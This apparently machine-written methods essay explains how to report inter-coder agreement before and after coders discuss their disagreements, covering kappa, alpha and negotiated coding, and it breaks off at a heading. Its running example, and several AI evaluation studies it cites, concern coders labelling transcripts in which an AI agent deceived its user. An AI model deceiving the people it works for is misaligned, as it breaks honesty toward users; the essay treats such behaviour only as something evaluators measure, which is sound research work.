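# Reporting agreement between coders before and after they discuss their disagreements

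## Independent labels, resolved labels and how agreement is measured

In the social and medical sciences, coding means assigning labels to material such as text, images or recordings so that researchers can count and compare what it contains. A coder may label newspaper articles by their tone towards a candidate, or patient files by whether they show signs that a disease has progressed. Researchers who evaluate AI systems use the same method when they read conversation transcripts and mark those in which the system deceived its user. Each unit that receives a label, such as a transcript, is called an item.

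When labels depend on judgement, a careful study has at least two coders label the same items and measures how often they agree. The coders then settle their disagreements, very often by discussing them, and the researchers analyse the resulting single set of labels. An agreement figure can describe the labels before that discussion or after it. The two figures mean different things, and readers cannot always tell which one a publication reports.

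### The stages of a coding study

A study begins with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that coders apply. A codebook for deception, for example, has to settle whether an omission counts and whether the coder needs evidence of intent. In a calibration round, the people who wrote it try it on a small batch of items, discuss where they applied it differently, and rewrite it. A project may need several rounds. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends filling the early rounds with corner cases and difficult items, because changing a rule during the main coding can force coders to redo earlier items. Researchers normally discard the labels from these rounds once the codebook is stable.

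Coders then train on practice items. According to *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012), research teams commonly set in advance the level of agreement coders must reach on these items before they code the real ones.

In the main round, each coder labels every item before seeing or discussing anyone else's labels. These are the independent labels, and the researchers compute agreement from them. An item on which the independent labels differ is a contested item. Resolving the disagreements leaves one resolved label per item, and the researchers use the resolved labels in their analysis, such as calculating the rate of deception or comparing two AI systems.

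If two coders label 200 items and then resolve their disagreements, the study has 400 independent labels and 200 resolved ones. Researchers usually publish only the resolved labels and report the independent ones as a single agreement statistic. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe this as the most common practice for language datasets. To see what information is lost, they analyzed three datasets whose creators had kept the individual labels. For one label, "disgust", 27 of the 82 coders had very low agreement with the majority label that would have replaced their individual labels.

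### Ways of resolving disagreements

In discussion to consensus, the original coders talk through each contested item until they agree on a label. *DECOR* (2026), a study of deception by language models, had two experts separately label 600 scenarios, once for the model's thoughts and once for its response. They disagreed on 86 of the 1,200 labels (7.2%) and settled all 86 by discussion. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) used a more formal procedure. Its two authors scored 4,134 AI responses to people seeking advice. When their scores differed by two points or more, both reread the notes on the scenario, exchanged scores and written justifications, and then assigned a final score together, which could be one that neither had given at first. They tracked one-point gaps but did not formally adjudicate them.

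Majority vote needs at least three coders. *Four Bridges* (2026) used three language models as coders to classify an AI agent's behaviour in a game that gives the agent reasons to deceive. In the baseline condition, all three agreed on 346 of 392 classifications and two of the three agreed on another 45. The one case without a majority went to human review. After the vote, the labels from the 45 split decisions look the same as the 346 unanimous ones.

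When only two coders have labelled everything, researchers can have a third coder decide the items they disagree on. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compares this method with consensus between the original pathologists. A third expert may bring the labels closer to general expert opinion, but also adds another set of decision habits, which could make the labels less consistent. In that dataset the two methods differed by 30 dividing cells, or 0.22% of the total, although in other studies the choice of who decides can change the results.

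An adjudicator is another person who decides the final label, usually after seeing the earlier ones. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, had two of four oncologists answer each of 500 questions about patients with a blood cancer. The two gave matching answers to 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the rest, after which 28.6% of the questions were kept and 6.2% were excluded, so adjudication also determined which items the study contained. An adjudicator may also try to find out why coders differed, which the final label alone doesn't show. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, gives three possible explanations: one coder missed something, one chose a wrong label, or the coders hold different views.

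We only partly know how common each method is, because so many publications don't report which one they used. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those with labels to resolve, 34% used majority vote, 14% had skilled people decide by hand, and 46% did not report the method clearly or at all. One of the survey's three authors labelled every publication, with repeated checks, so the survey has no agreement figure, but the share with unclear or missing reports is large enough that this hardly matters.

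### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Take an invented study. Two coders, A and B, read 200 transcripts of an AI agent working for a user, and each decides alone whether the agent deceived the user. Their independent labels fall into four cells:

| | B: deceived | B: did not deceive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: deceived** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **A: did not deceive** | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

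Percent agreement is the share of items with matching labels. The coders match on 30 + 140 = 170 transcripts, so the observed agreement, Po, is 170/200 = 0.85. The other 30 transcripts are contested.

Some of those matches would occur even if both coders assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. Coder A labels 50 of 200 transcripts "deceived", a rate of 0.25, and coder B labels 40, a rate of 0.20. Random labels at these rates would both be "deceived" with probability 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and both be "did not deceive" with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The chance agreement, Pe, is the sum, 0.65.

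Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, rescales the observed agreement so that chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Of 200 possible matches in the transcripts, chance alone would produce 130. The coders matched 170 times, which is 40 of the 70 possible matches beyond chance, so their chance-corrected agreement is 40/70, or about 0.57. A negative value would mean that the coders matched less often than chance.

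A kappa from 200 transcripts is an estimate, and another 200 would give a somewhat different one. The usual approximate standard error, which *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, applies to its own kappas, is

SE = √[ Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²) ] = √[ 0.85 × 0.15 / (200 × 0.35²) ] ≈ 0.072

where n is the number of items. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.43 to 0.71. This is Cohen's own formula, and Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that it tends to overstate the uncertainty. In their example with 200 cases it gives a variance of 0.0038 where the correct large-sample value is 0.0029. Their longer formula shrinks the standard error for the deception table to 0.069 and the interval to 0.44 to 0.71,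 a small correction. Both intervals cover only the luck of which transcripts the study happened to draw. Neither allows for what would happen with two different coders.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own labelling rate, so a systematic difference between coders can raise the score. If A alone had called all 30 contested transcripts in the deception table deceptive, A would have applied a looser standard throughout. Percent agreement would stay at 0.85, but chance agreement would fall to 0.64 and kappa would rise to 0.58. Kappa is 0.57 when the 30 are split evenly, so the objection is correct but makes little difference for this table.

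### More than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. It has the same form, but the observed agreement is averaged over all pairs of coders and the chance agreement is calculated from the pooled label frequencies. In the deception table, 90 of the 400 labels are "deceived", a pooled frequency of 0.225. This gives a chance agreement of 0.651 and a coefficient of 0.57.

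Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. For the deception table Do is 0.15 and De about 0.35, so alpha is also 0.57. Alpha is more useful with less tidy data, because it can be calculated when labels are missing and, on an ordered scale, can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate it with five coders who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner" and left 41 of the 200 possible ratings blank. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation uses the order of the scale, and 0.48 if it treats the four points as unrelated categories.

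One coefficient for a whole group can hide differences between pairs of coders or between distinctions in the codebook. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three people labeled 156 scenarios by whether an AI agent should act, ask first, request something or refuse. They agreed more on whether the agent should act (alpha = 0.54) than on which of the four options it should take (alpha = 0.44). Pairwise kappas for whether it should act ranged from 0.47 to 0.60.

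### Rare labels

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it often makes coders look more reliable than they are. In Hallgren's example, two coders each label 10% of patients as depressed at random. They will agree on 82% of patients, nearly always because both said "not depressed".

Kappa has the opposite problem, since it can be low even when percent agreement is high. If we move 28 of the 30 transcripts that both coders called deceptive into the "neither" cell of the deception table, the coders still disagree on 30 transcripts and percent agreement is still 0.85. But A now calls only 22 transcripts deceptive and B only 12, so chance agreement rises to 0.84 and kappa drops to 0.04. Methodologists call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

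High agreement with a low kappa turns up regularly in evaluations of AI systems, where the behaviour of interest may be rare. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, includes 53 transcripts that two people rated. They agreed 68% of the time on one part of the questionnaire, with a kappa of 0.27, and 76% of the time on the other, with a kappa of 0.14. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on AI summaries of court rulings, two sets of ratings on one quality scale matched exactly for 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Kappa is zero whenever one coder gives every item the same label and the other does not. If coder B always says "correct" and coder A says it 95% of the time, observed agreement and chance agreement (0.95 × 1) are both 0.95. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on AI harms that people describe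 on social media, reports zeros of this kind.

Kappa stays close to raw agreement when chance agreement is low. In *Drift-Bench* (2026), two coders sorted 198 responses into five personality types and agreed on 81%, slightly less than A and B, but their kappa was 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.20, compared with 0.65 in the deception table. Five equally common labels would produce the same 0.20.

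Researchers disagree about the remedy. Hallgren rejects percent agreement as a measure of reliability, and Klie and colleagues advise against it, especially as the only figure reported. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it alongside kappa and alpha because skewed labels are common in safety evaluation and can lower chance-corrected figures even when judges mostly agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* adds Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates, and describes its reliability as strong on that basis. That description seems too generous where a coder used only one label, because such data give no evidence that the coder would recognise items that belong under the other label.

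The four cell counts are more informative than any of the coefficients. In the original table, at least one coder suspected deception in 60 transcripts, and both did in 30 of those. In the altered table, both did in only 2 of 32. If the study is about deception, the low kappa is a valid reason for concern, however many transcripts both coders labeled honest.

### Verbal bands

Authors often describe kappa with an adjective. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect". A kappa of 0.57 is therefore "moderate" on this scale, but it is "weak" on McHugh's stricter scale and "fair" in *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a guide for university researchers from UCSB Research Data Services. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification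 System* applies both the Landis and Koch scale and McHugh's.

Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. Even on a single scale, the adjective may be uncertain, since the interval from 0.43 to 0.71 covers both "moderate" and "substantial". An overall adjective can also hide low agreement on part of the data. The coders for *DECOR* reached "almost perfect" kappas of 0.87 for thoughts and 0.84 for responses, but kappa was 0.55 for responses in the education scenarios.

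Hayes and Krippendorff suggest that it is more useful to choose a minimum acceptable value and estimate the probability that the true value is below it. In their newspaper example, that probability is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80. The choice of minimum still needs a justification, and it should depend on what the labels are for.

### Reliability, validity and the data that reliability requires

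Reliability is the degree to which other coders, working separately with the same codebook, would produce the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture what they are meant to capture. If the codebook for the 200 transcripts defined deception as any false statement, two coders could agree almost perfectly and still label honest mistakes as deception and miss an agent that misled its user by leaving something out. This is why the codebook for *DECOR* includes concealment and vague framing as well as invented facts.

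In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the human raters agreed on something other than the written question. The question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal at any point in the conversation, but the raters independently stopped counting such offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Their shared reading may even be the more sensible one, but a reader could not tell from a figure for agreement between them that they had departed from the wording.

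Low reliability also casts doubt on validity, because labels that depend on who assigned them are a poor record of the transcripts. But some subjects may have no single correct label, and Klie and colleagues caution against taking every low figure as a sign of careless work.

Calculating agreement doesn't show whether the coders worked alone, so the study's design has to ensure that they did. Hayes and Krippendorff make this a condition of measuring reliability. Their "reliability data" must come from different coders who work independently under common instructions. The items should be at least roughly a random sample of the material, and the coders should be of a kind that other researchers could find elsewhere.

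Krippendorff sets even stricter conditions in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for coding text. Coders must not communicate about the task, and they must have no instructions other than the written ones. He warns against choosing close acquaintances or people with a stake in the outcome, and against undocumented training. He also lists settling uncertainties by consensus among the practices that inflate agreement, so agreement after discussion cannot be read as reliability.

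Many published studies meet these conditions only in part. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* used its own authors as its two raters, and *DECOR* used two specialists in deception by language models. Both pairs may have shared assumptions that their codebooks do not contain. In the invented study, the cells of 30, 20, 10 and 140 count as reliability data if A and B shared only the codebook when they labeled the transcripts. The 200 labels they have after discussing the 30 transcripts they disagreed on do not count as reliability data.

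## Online course transcripts: agreement before and after negotiation

Some researchers treat discussion between coders as part of the measurement. Garrison, Cleveland-Innes and colleagues (2006) argued for this in research on online learning, in *Revisiting methodological issues in transcript analysis*. In their method, which they call negotiated coding, two coders label messages independently, then discuss and revise their labels. The negotiated agreement is the share of messages on which the revised labels match. They also report the agreement before discussion, so readers can compare the two figures for the same messages.

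### The coding procedure

The messages came from online discussions in two graduate programmes at Athabasca University in Canada. Two coders labelled them using the Community of Inquiry framework, a theory of online learning that Garrison and two co-authors published in 2000. It describes a course discussion in terms of three "presences". Cognitive presence is the progress of an inquiry from a puzzling question to an answer students can apply. Social presence covers emotion, open communication and group cohesion. Teaching presence covers course design, guiding discussion and direct instruction.

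Each presence has three or four categories. The coders normally gave each message three labels, one for each presence. They chose the most prominent category, or zero if the message showed no sign of that presence. For example, a message in which a student invites others to work together and connects two of their ideas could receive "group cohesion" for social presence, "integration" for cognitive presence and zero for teaching presence.

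The coders first practised with a trainer, and their difficulties led the researchers to simplify the task. The framework lists indicators more detailed than its categories, but several indicators often fitted the same message, so the researchers told the coders to assign only categories. They also had the coders treat each whole message as one item. Students' posts ranged from a single phrase to several badly formed paragraphs, so coders who divided them up would have had to decide for themselves where each unit ended.

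In the main coding, each coder labelled a transcript alone. The two then met by audio conference and went through it message by message. When their labels differed, each coder argued for their own. Sometimes one adopted the other's label or both moved to a category neither had chosen. If they could not agree, they recorded a disagreement or referred the message to the researchers. Garrison and colleagues describe the process as slow and arduous.

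### Agreement in four transcripts

The paper gives counts for four transcripts. A message is considered a match only if the coders chose the same categories for all three presences.

| Transcript | Messages | Matched before discussion | Reconciled by discussion | Left unsettled | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 41 | 18 | 1 | 68% | 98% |
| 2 | 52 | 14 | 33 | 4 | 27% | 90% |
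| 3 | 43 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 41% | 72% |
| 4 | 91 | 33 | 52 | 0 | 36% | 93% |
| **All** | **246** | **106** | **116** | **17** | **43%** | **90%** |

Across the four transcripts, the coders agreed on 106 of 246 messages before discussion and on 222 after it. More than half of those 222 came from the audio conferences.

The counts for transcripts 2 and 4 fall seven messages short of their totals. Six of the seven are probably the repeated and removed messages, which Garrison and colleagues meant to leave out of the totals. Dropping all seven from the totals would change overall agreement only slightly, to 44% before discussion and 93% after.

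A message counted as a match only if the coders agreed on all three presences, so the 43% figure understates how often they agreed on each one. If they agreed equally often on each presence, and agreement on one was independent of agreement on the others, 43% agreement on whole messages would correspond to about 76% on each presence, since 0.755³ ≈ 0.43. The paper doesn't break the results down by presence. It also has no table of which categories the coders confused, so readers can't calculate kappa from it.

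In the text, Garrison and colleagues report agreement on "approximately 80% of all messages", which matches neither overall figure. The 80% may cover a larger set of transcripts, since the wider project included 19 course groups, but they do not explain the difference. They take the 80% as a sign that the coding scheme is accurate and that the framework validly describes how online discussions work.

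### The case for negotiation

Their reasons for negotiating are stronger than that inference. Coders who are new to a codebook make slips, such as misremembering a definition or missing a sentence because they are tired after several hours of reading. A comparison of independent labels counts each slip as a disagreement, although the two coders may understand the category in the same way. They can correct the slip in a few seconds when they reread the message together.

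Other disagreements come from the concepts themselves. It is hard to define "integration" precisely enough to settle in advance whether every message connects ideas or only lists them. Garrison and colleagues argue that coders who work with such rich concepts will probably need to negotiate a shared meaning. Simpler categories could raise agreement, but Garrison and colleagues warn that an overly simple scheme may limit what an exploratory study can discover. If a study aims to develop a theory of online learning, a message that two informed readers understand differently may be among the most useful in the transcript, because it shows where the theory is unclear.

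They also value negotiation as training. Coders who have to defend their choices learn the codebook, and the researchers learn which parts of it need work. Such training should raise agreement before discussion on later transcripts. The figures of 68, 27, 41 and 36% show no such rise if the coders worked through the transcripts in numbered order, but the paper does not give the order.

These are good reasons to hold the discussions, and perhaps to use the resolved labels in the analysis, but they don't make agreement after discussion a measure of reliability. Medical studies have tested the separate question of whether discussion makes labels more accurate.

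Garrison and colleagues warn that negotiated coding "raises significant questions about what constitutes reliability". They also warn of a loss of data, because the individual coders' viewpoints are hard to recover after negotiation. Their software kept each coder's original labels beside the reconciled ones. But a coder who has argued through one transcript reads the next one differently and is unlikely to regain the earlier outlook. This affects even the figures from before discussion, because by the last transcript the coders had already negotiated over the others and may have shared understandings that were never in the codebook.

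### What independent labels allow researchers to infer

Krippendorff points out that researchers cannot observe reliability directly, so they have to infer it from the agreement between coders who work independently.

Suppose that every transcript in the deception study has a correct label, that each coder gets it wrong with probability e, and that an error by one coder makes an error by the other no more or less likely. On a yes/no label, the coders match if both are right or both are wrong:

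P(match) = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

A and B matched on 85% of transcripts. Setting the formula equal to 0.85 gives 2e(1 − e) = 0.15, and so e ≈ 0.08. (The equation has another solution, 0.92, which would mean that both coders were almost always wrong. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, but any reasonable training would.)

Each coder would then have mislabelled about 16 of the 200 transcripts. The probability that both mislabelled a given transcript would be e² ≈ 0.007, which is one or two transcripts in 200. Nearly all of the 170 matching labels would therefore be correct, so a match between two coders who worked separately is evidence about the transcript as well as about the coders.

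Real coders are unlikely to meet these assumptions fully. Some transcripts are hard for everyone, and two coders with the same background may make the same mistakes. If so, they make more errors together than the formula allows for, and the true error rate is above 0.08.

A more general version of the formula covers shared errors. Let b be the probability that both coders mislabel the same transcript. Each coder is then wrong alone with probability e − b, and

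P(match) = 1 − 2(e − b)

If the errors are unrelated, b equals e² and this reduces to the first formula. Discussion removes the differences between the coders' labels, so if an agreed label is wrong, both coders are wrong. Once they have settled every transcript, b equals e and the probability of a match is 1. This is true whether they are wrong about 1% of the transcripts or 40%, so the agreement no longer contains any information about e.

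### Kappa after discussion in the deception study

Suppose A and B now discuss the 30 contested transcripts and settle 27 of them. They decide that the agent deceived the user in 15 of the 27 and did not in the other 12. Their revised labels are:

| | B: deceived | B: did not deceive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: deceived** | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| **A: did not deceive** | 1 | 152 | 153 |
| **Total** | 46 | 154 | 200 |

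Observed agreement is now 197/200 = 0.985 and chance agreement is 0.643, so

κ = (0.985 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) ≈ 0.96

Kappa was 0.57 before the discussion, which is "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. After the discussion it was "almost perfect", although the coders had not labelled any new transcripts or changed the codebook. The usual standard error would give a narrow 95% interval for the later kappa, from 0.91 to 1.00.

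If a reader took the 0.985 for agreement between independent labels, the first formula would give an error rate below 1%, but the actual rate could be much higher. On a yes/no question, exactly one coder was right about each contested transcript. Under the assumptions above, the 197 agreed labels would contain one or two errors if discussion always ended with the correct label, and about 28 if it always ended with the wrong one. The table and the kappa would be the same in both cases.

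If A and B settled all 30 disagreements, kappa would be 1 by construction. It would also be 1 for two coders who labelled at random without reading the transcripts and then settled every disagreement. At A's and B's labelling rates, those coders would match by chance on about 130 transcripts and have 70 left to settle.

Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson on research methods, calls it circular to present agreement reached through discussion as evidence of reliability, because it does not show whether a third coder with only the codebook would reach the same conclusions.

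The figure after discussion measures how often two particular people can settle their differences. In the online course study, the coders reconciled all 52 of their recorded differences in transcript 4 but only 13 of 25 in transcript 3. This contrast is a good reason to look closely at transcript 3, where the messages may have been unclear or the categories a poor fit. But a high figure after discussion does not support the conclusion that Garrison and colleagues drew about the accuracy of their scheme. The 43% agreement before discussion is better evidence of accuracy. Even allowing for the strict rule for a match, it suggests that two trained coders often applied the categories differently.

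A team can benefit from negotiation and still measure reliability. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a guide to qualitative analysis, advises researchers who build a codebook by consensus to reserve new items and code them independently before any discussion. A and B could negotiate over their 200 transcripts, write down what they learned, and then label new transcripts separately.

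The new figure would still partly reflect what the two coders had learned from each other. Third Bit describes a study of why software bugs go unfixed, in which kappa rose from one round of sorting to the next, possibly because the researchers had come to share an understanding of the categories. That can happen even if the written codebook stays the same. Having a newcomer code with only the codebook would be a stricter test.

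### Reliability and negotiated agreement as separate results

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, report results from both before and after coders negotiate their disagreements. They use "intercoder reliability" only for independent coding and call the result of discussion "intercoder agreement".

The study used 101 interviews with people at think tanks, government research units and similar organisations. The principal investigator and an undergraduate assistant developed a codebook of 60 codes, nine of them broad and the rest more detailed. Because the interviewees often wandered from topic to topic, the coders had trouble agreeing where a relevant passage began and ended. The investigator therefore marked the passages, coded them, and gave the assistant a copy showing the marks but not the codes. After many rounds of coding and revision,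 reliability levelled off at 54% for all codes and 65% for the broad ones. Negotiation then raised agreement to 96% and 97%, respectively.

Campbell and colleagues calculate these percentages from only the passages to which at least one coder applied a given code, whereas an ordinary percentage of matching labels also includes passages to which neither coder applied it. By the same rule, A and B agreed on "deceived" in 30 of 60 transcripts (50%) before their discussion and in 45 of 48 (94%) after it. The rise in the interview study is therefore almost the same size as the rise in the invented one.

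They also did not correct for chance. This probably matters less than it would for a yes/no label, because accidental matches are rarer with so many codes. Their other reason, that Krippendorff's alpha assumes all codes are equally likely, is wrong because alpha calculates the expected disagreement from how often the coders used each code.

The most unusual part of their report is a record of which coder gave way. The coders reconciled 91% of their disagreements. The assistant deferred to the investigator in 69% of these cases, and the investigator to the assistant in 31%. Campbell and colleagues calculate from this that the investigator's original codes were correct 87% of the time and the assistant's 75%. "Correct" here means only that the code was kept after negotiation, so a coder with more authority or more stamina in an argument would also score well.

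The researchers acknowledge that a student may defer to a professor out of respect for the professor's knowledge or because of intimidation, and that a change in posture may be enough to signal that the professor is unsure. They discussed this with the assistant and concluded that deference had not been a serious problem, since the investigator had conceded nearly a third of the settled cases and 9% of the disagreements had remained unsettled. These figures are evidence against simple obedience. The conversation is weaker evidence, because an assistant who felt unable to contradict the investigator about a code might also feel unable to contradict the investigator about deference. The researchers grant that it is probably impossible to be sure how much deference affected the results.

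The usefulness of the negotiated figure depends on how the codes will be used. Campbell and colleagues wanted to find every passage on a given theme, not to compute statistics, and the investigator reread the interviews when he wrote up the results. A doubtful code does little harm for this purpose, and it is useful to know that two people could nearly always agree, after discussion, on which codes belonged to a passage. The record of concessions also gave the team some basis for having the investigator alone apply the codes that required expert knowledge.

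But they go further and suggest that such a coder can be reasonably confident that equally knowledgeable coders would mostly agree. The 96% cannot support this, because no second coder with the same knowledge took part. To test it, they would have needed another specialist to code some of the interviews independently.

Their distinction is easy to overlook in practice. Campbell and colleagues asked researchers on seven other interview projects how they had coded their material, and some had calculated agreement only after resolving as many disagreements as they could. Campbell and colleagues themselves write, in a summary of the online course study, that negotiation raised reliability from 43% to 80%. The 43% matches the table for the four transcripts, while the 80% is the unexplained figure from the text.

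### Studies that need no coefficient

Some qualitative researchers question whether a study needs to measure agreement. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reviewed papers from two conferences on how people use computers. Of 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, only 32 reported a measure of agreement between coders. Another 118 described some way of reaching agreement but gave no measure.

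McDonald and colleagues think the omission is often justified. In grounded theory, a method for building theories from data, codes are working notes that researchers keep revising, and the theory is the result. An ethnographer who has spent years in a community interprets field notes with knowledge that a second coder would not have. In some participatory projects, the people under study interpret the material themselves. McDonald and colleagues add that demanding agreement can do harm if it sidelines the perspectives of marginalised groups.

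In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke make a stronger objection based on reflexive thematic analysis, their own method for finding patterns of meaning in texts such as interviews. The researcher develops themes through repeated reading, without a codebook, and treats his or her own perspective as a resource. In one of their examples, a study of how people write about weight loss, the researcher developed the theme "weight-loss activity as good for every woman". Another researcher could organise the same texts around a different idea without either being wrong.

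The calculation with e assumed that each item has a correct label, which a coder can get wrong. Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis reject that assumption, so an agreement coefficient would have nothing to estimate. However, Braun and Clarke regard measures of agreement as a normal part of other thematic analysis approaches, in which several coders apply a fixed codebook.

Braun and Clarke's argument does not support publishing a negotiated figure in place of an independent one. They also criticise consensus coding and reports of how often each theme occurs. A study that follows their method has no agreement figure, but it also reports no theme percentages that would need one.

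*Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* accepts that researchers should choose checks that suit their method, such as asking participants to review the findings, but recommends that they also seek external reliability when appropriate. McDonald and colleagues are more specific about when to measure agreement between coders. They see a strong argument for it if the findings depend on frequency counts, and they also recommend it when coders divide the material between them or apply codes that the researchers fixed in advance.

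They followed this advice in their own review. To decide which conference papers counted as qualitative, two of them coded 70 papers and obtained a kappa of 0.85. The two then discussed their seven disagreements and divided the remaining papers between them. Later they recorded whether each paper mentioned certain practices, such as the use of a coefficient. They didn't calculate agreement for this step because it took little or no interpretation.

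That seems reasonable for spotting a term in a methods section. Their more general remark, that binary coding probably needs only one coder, goes too far. A and B chose between only two labels and still disagreed on 30 of 200 transcripts, because recognising deception takes judgement.

By this standard, the online course study needed a measure of agreement between independent labels. Garrison and colleagues regard their work as qualitative and exploratory, but after negotiating a transcript, their coders counted how often each category occurred. Anyone who uses those counts should know that the coders initially agreed on 43% of the messages. A deception rate calculated from the 200 transcripts is also a frequency, so it should be reported with the kappa of 0.57.

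## Medical ratings: whether agreed labels are more accurate and more repeatable

High agreement after discussion is poor evidence of reliability, but discussion may still improve the labels. The agreed labels may be more accurate. They may also be more repeatable, meaning that another team that coded and discussed the same items would be more likely to arrive at the same labels. Medical researchers have tested both possibilities.

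If two teams disagree on 20% of items, and each item has one correct label, the teams' error rates add up to at least 20%, because at least one team is wrong wherever they disagree. Repeatable labels can still be wrong, since both teams can make the same mistake.

### Comparing two teams

To find out whether the resolved labels for the 200 deception transcripts are repeatable, the researchers would need two more coders, C and D, who have no contact with A and B. C and D would each label the transcripts alone with the same codebook, then settle their disagreements. Agreement between the two pairs' resolved labels would measure reliability in the ordinary sense, with each pair treated as a single coder. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of risk of bias instrument for non-randomized studies*, the plan for a study at four research centres, calls this inter-consensus reliability.

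A second team also gives some evidence on whether discussion improved the labels. Suppose, as before, that each coder is wrong about 8% of the transcripts and that the coders' errors are unrelated. Suppose also that each team settles all its disagreements and chooses the correct label in a share q of them. A resolved label is wrong if both coders began with the wrong label, or if they differed and settled on the wrong one:

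r = e² + 2e(1 − e)(1 − q)

Two teams with this error rate match with probability 1 − 2r(1 − r). For 200 transcripts, this gives:

| Disagreements settled correctly | Wrong labels per team | Matches between teams |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 197 |
| 80% | 7 | 186 |
| 50% | 16 | 170 |

At 50%, the coders would do as well by tossing a coin, and the two teams match no more often than A and B did before their discussion. The same is true if the junior coder in each team always defers to a senior coder who is no more accurate, because each team's resolved labels are then the senior coder's labels. If discussion does correct errors, two teams should agree more often than two individuals.

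### Risk-of-bias ratings by separate pairs

Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012) made this comparison for the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*. Researchers use the tool in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, to rate whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. They rate each trial as low, unclear or high risk in six domains. Two reviewers normally rate each trial separately and then agree on the ratings to publish.

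Hartling and her co-authors drew 154 trials at random from a set published in December 2006. For 124 of the trials, they compared the ratings of two individual reviewers from a pool of 12 at two centres. For the other 30, a pair of reviewers at each of four centres rated the trials independently and then reached consensus, and Hartling's team compared the four sets of agreed ratings.

| Domain | Kappa, two individual reviewers | Kappa, agreed ratings of four pairs |
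|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation (how the trial produced its random order) | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Allocation concealment (whether staff could foresee a patient's group) | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Other sources of bias | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Blinding, incomplete outcome data, selective reporting | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

The agreed ratings were no more repeatable than the individual ones, and in most domains they were less repeatable. If four pairs rated 30 trials at random, using the three ratings equally often, their kappa would fall between about −0.10 and 0.10 in 95% of such samples. The values in the bottom row are therefore consistent with chance agreement alone.

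The drop itself is less certain, because the two columns come from different trials and use different statistics. For individual reviewers, Hartling and colleagues used weighted kappa, which counts "low" against "unclear" as a smaller disagreement than "low" against "high". For the pairs, they used Fleiss' kappa, which counts all disagreements equally. The pairs also came from four centres and the individual reviewers from only two, so some of the drop may reflect differences between centres rather than discussion.

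Even so, the low figures for the pairs are hard to dismiss. All the reviewers had practised on five trials, discussed their disagreements by teleconference and received written decision rules. Agreement on overall risk was also only slight. Rare labels probably don't explain this, because the overall ratings in the full sample split almost evenly between high (46.8%) and unclear (52.6%).

The researchers found that reviewers who disagreed had mostly noticed the same facts but interpreted them differently. In one trial, patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient received, but the person who assessed the outcome did not. All four pairs of reviewers found this description, but two pairs rated the risk of bias related to blinding as low, one as unclear and one as high.

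This probably explains why consensus helped so little. Two reviewers who discuss their ratings can catch a sentence that one of them missed, but they cannot correct a misinterpretation of the tool that they share. Reviewers at one centre may have developed such a misinterpretation over years of working together. The simple calculation for C and D leaves out shared errors because it treats all errors as unrelated.

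Incomplete outcome data was an exception, because reviewers often based those ratings on different information from the same report. Agreement between the pairs was still slight after consensus, although consensus might be expected to help more in such cases.

Hartling and colleagues consider agreement between pairs the more meaningful measure, because systematic reviews publish the agreed ratings. They are right, because how often the two original reviewers agreed before they talked is weak evidence of whether the published rating would have been different at another centre.

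### Later comparisons between teams

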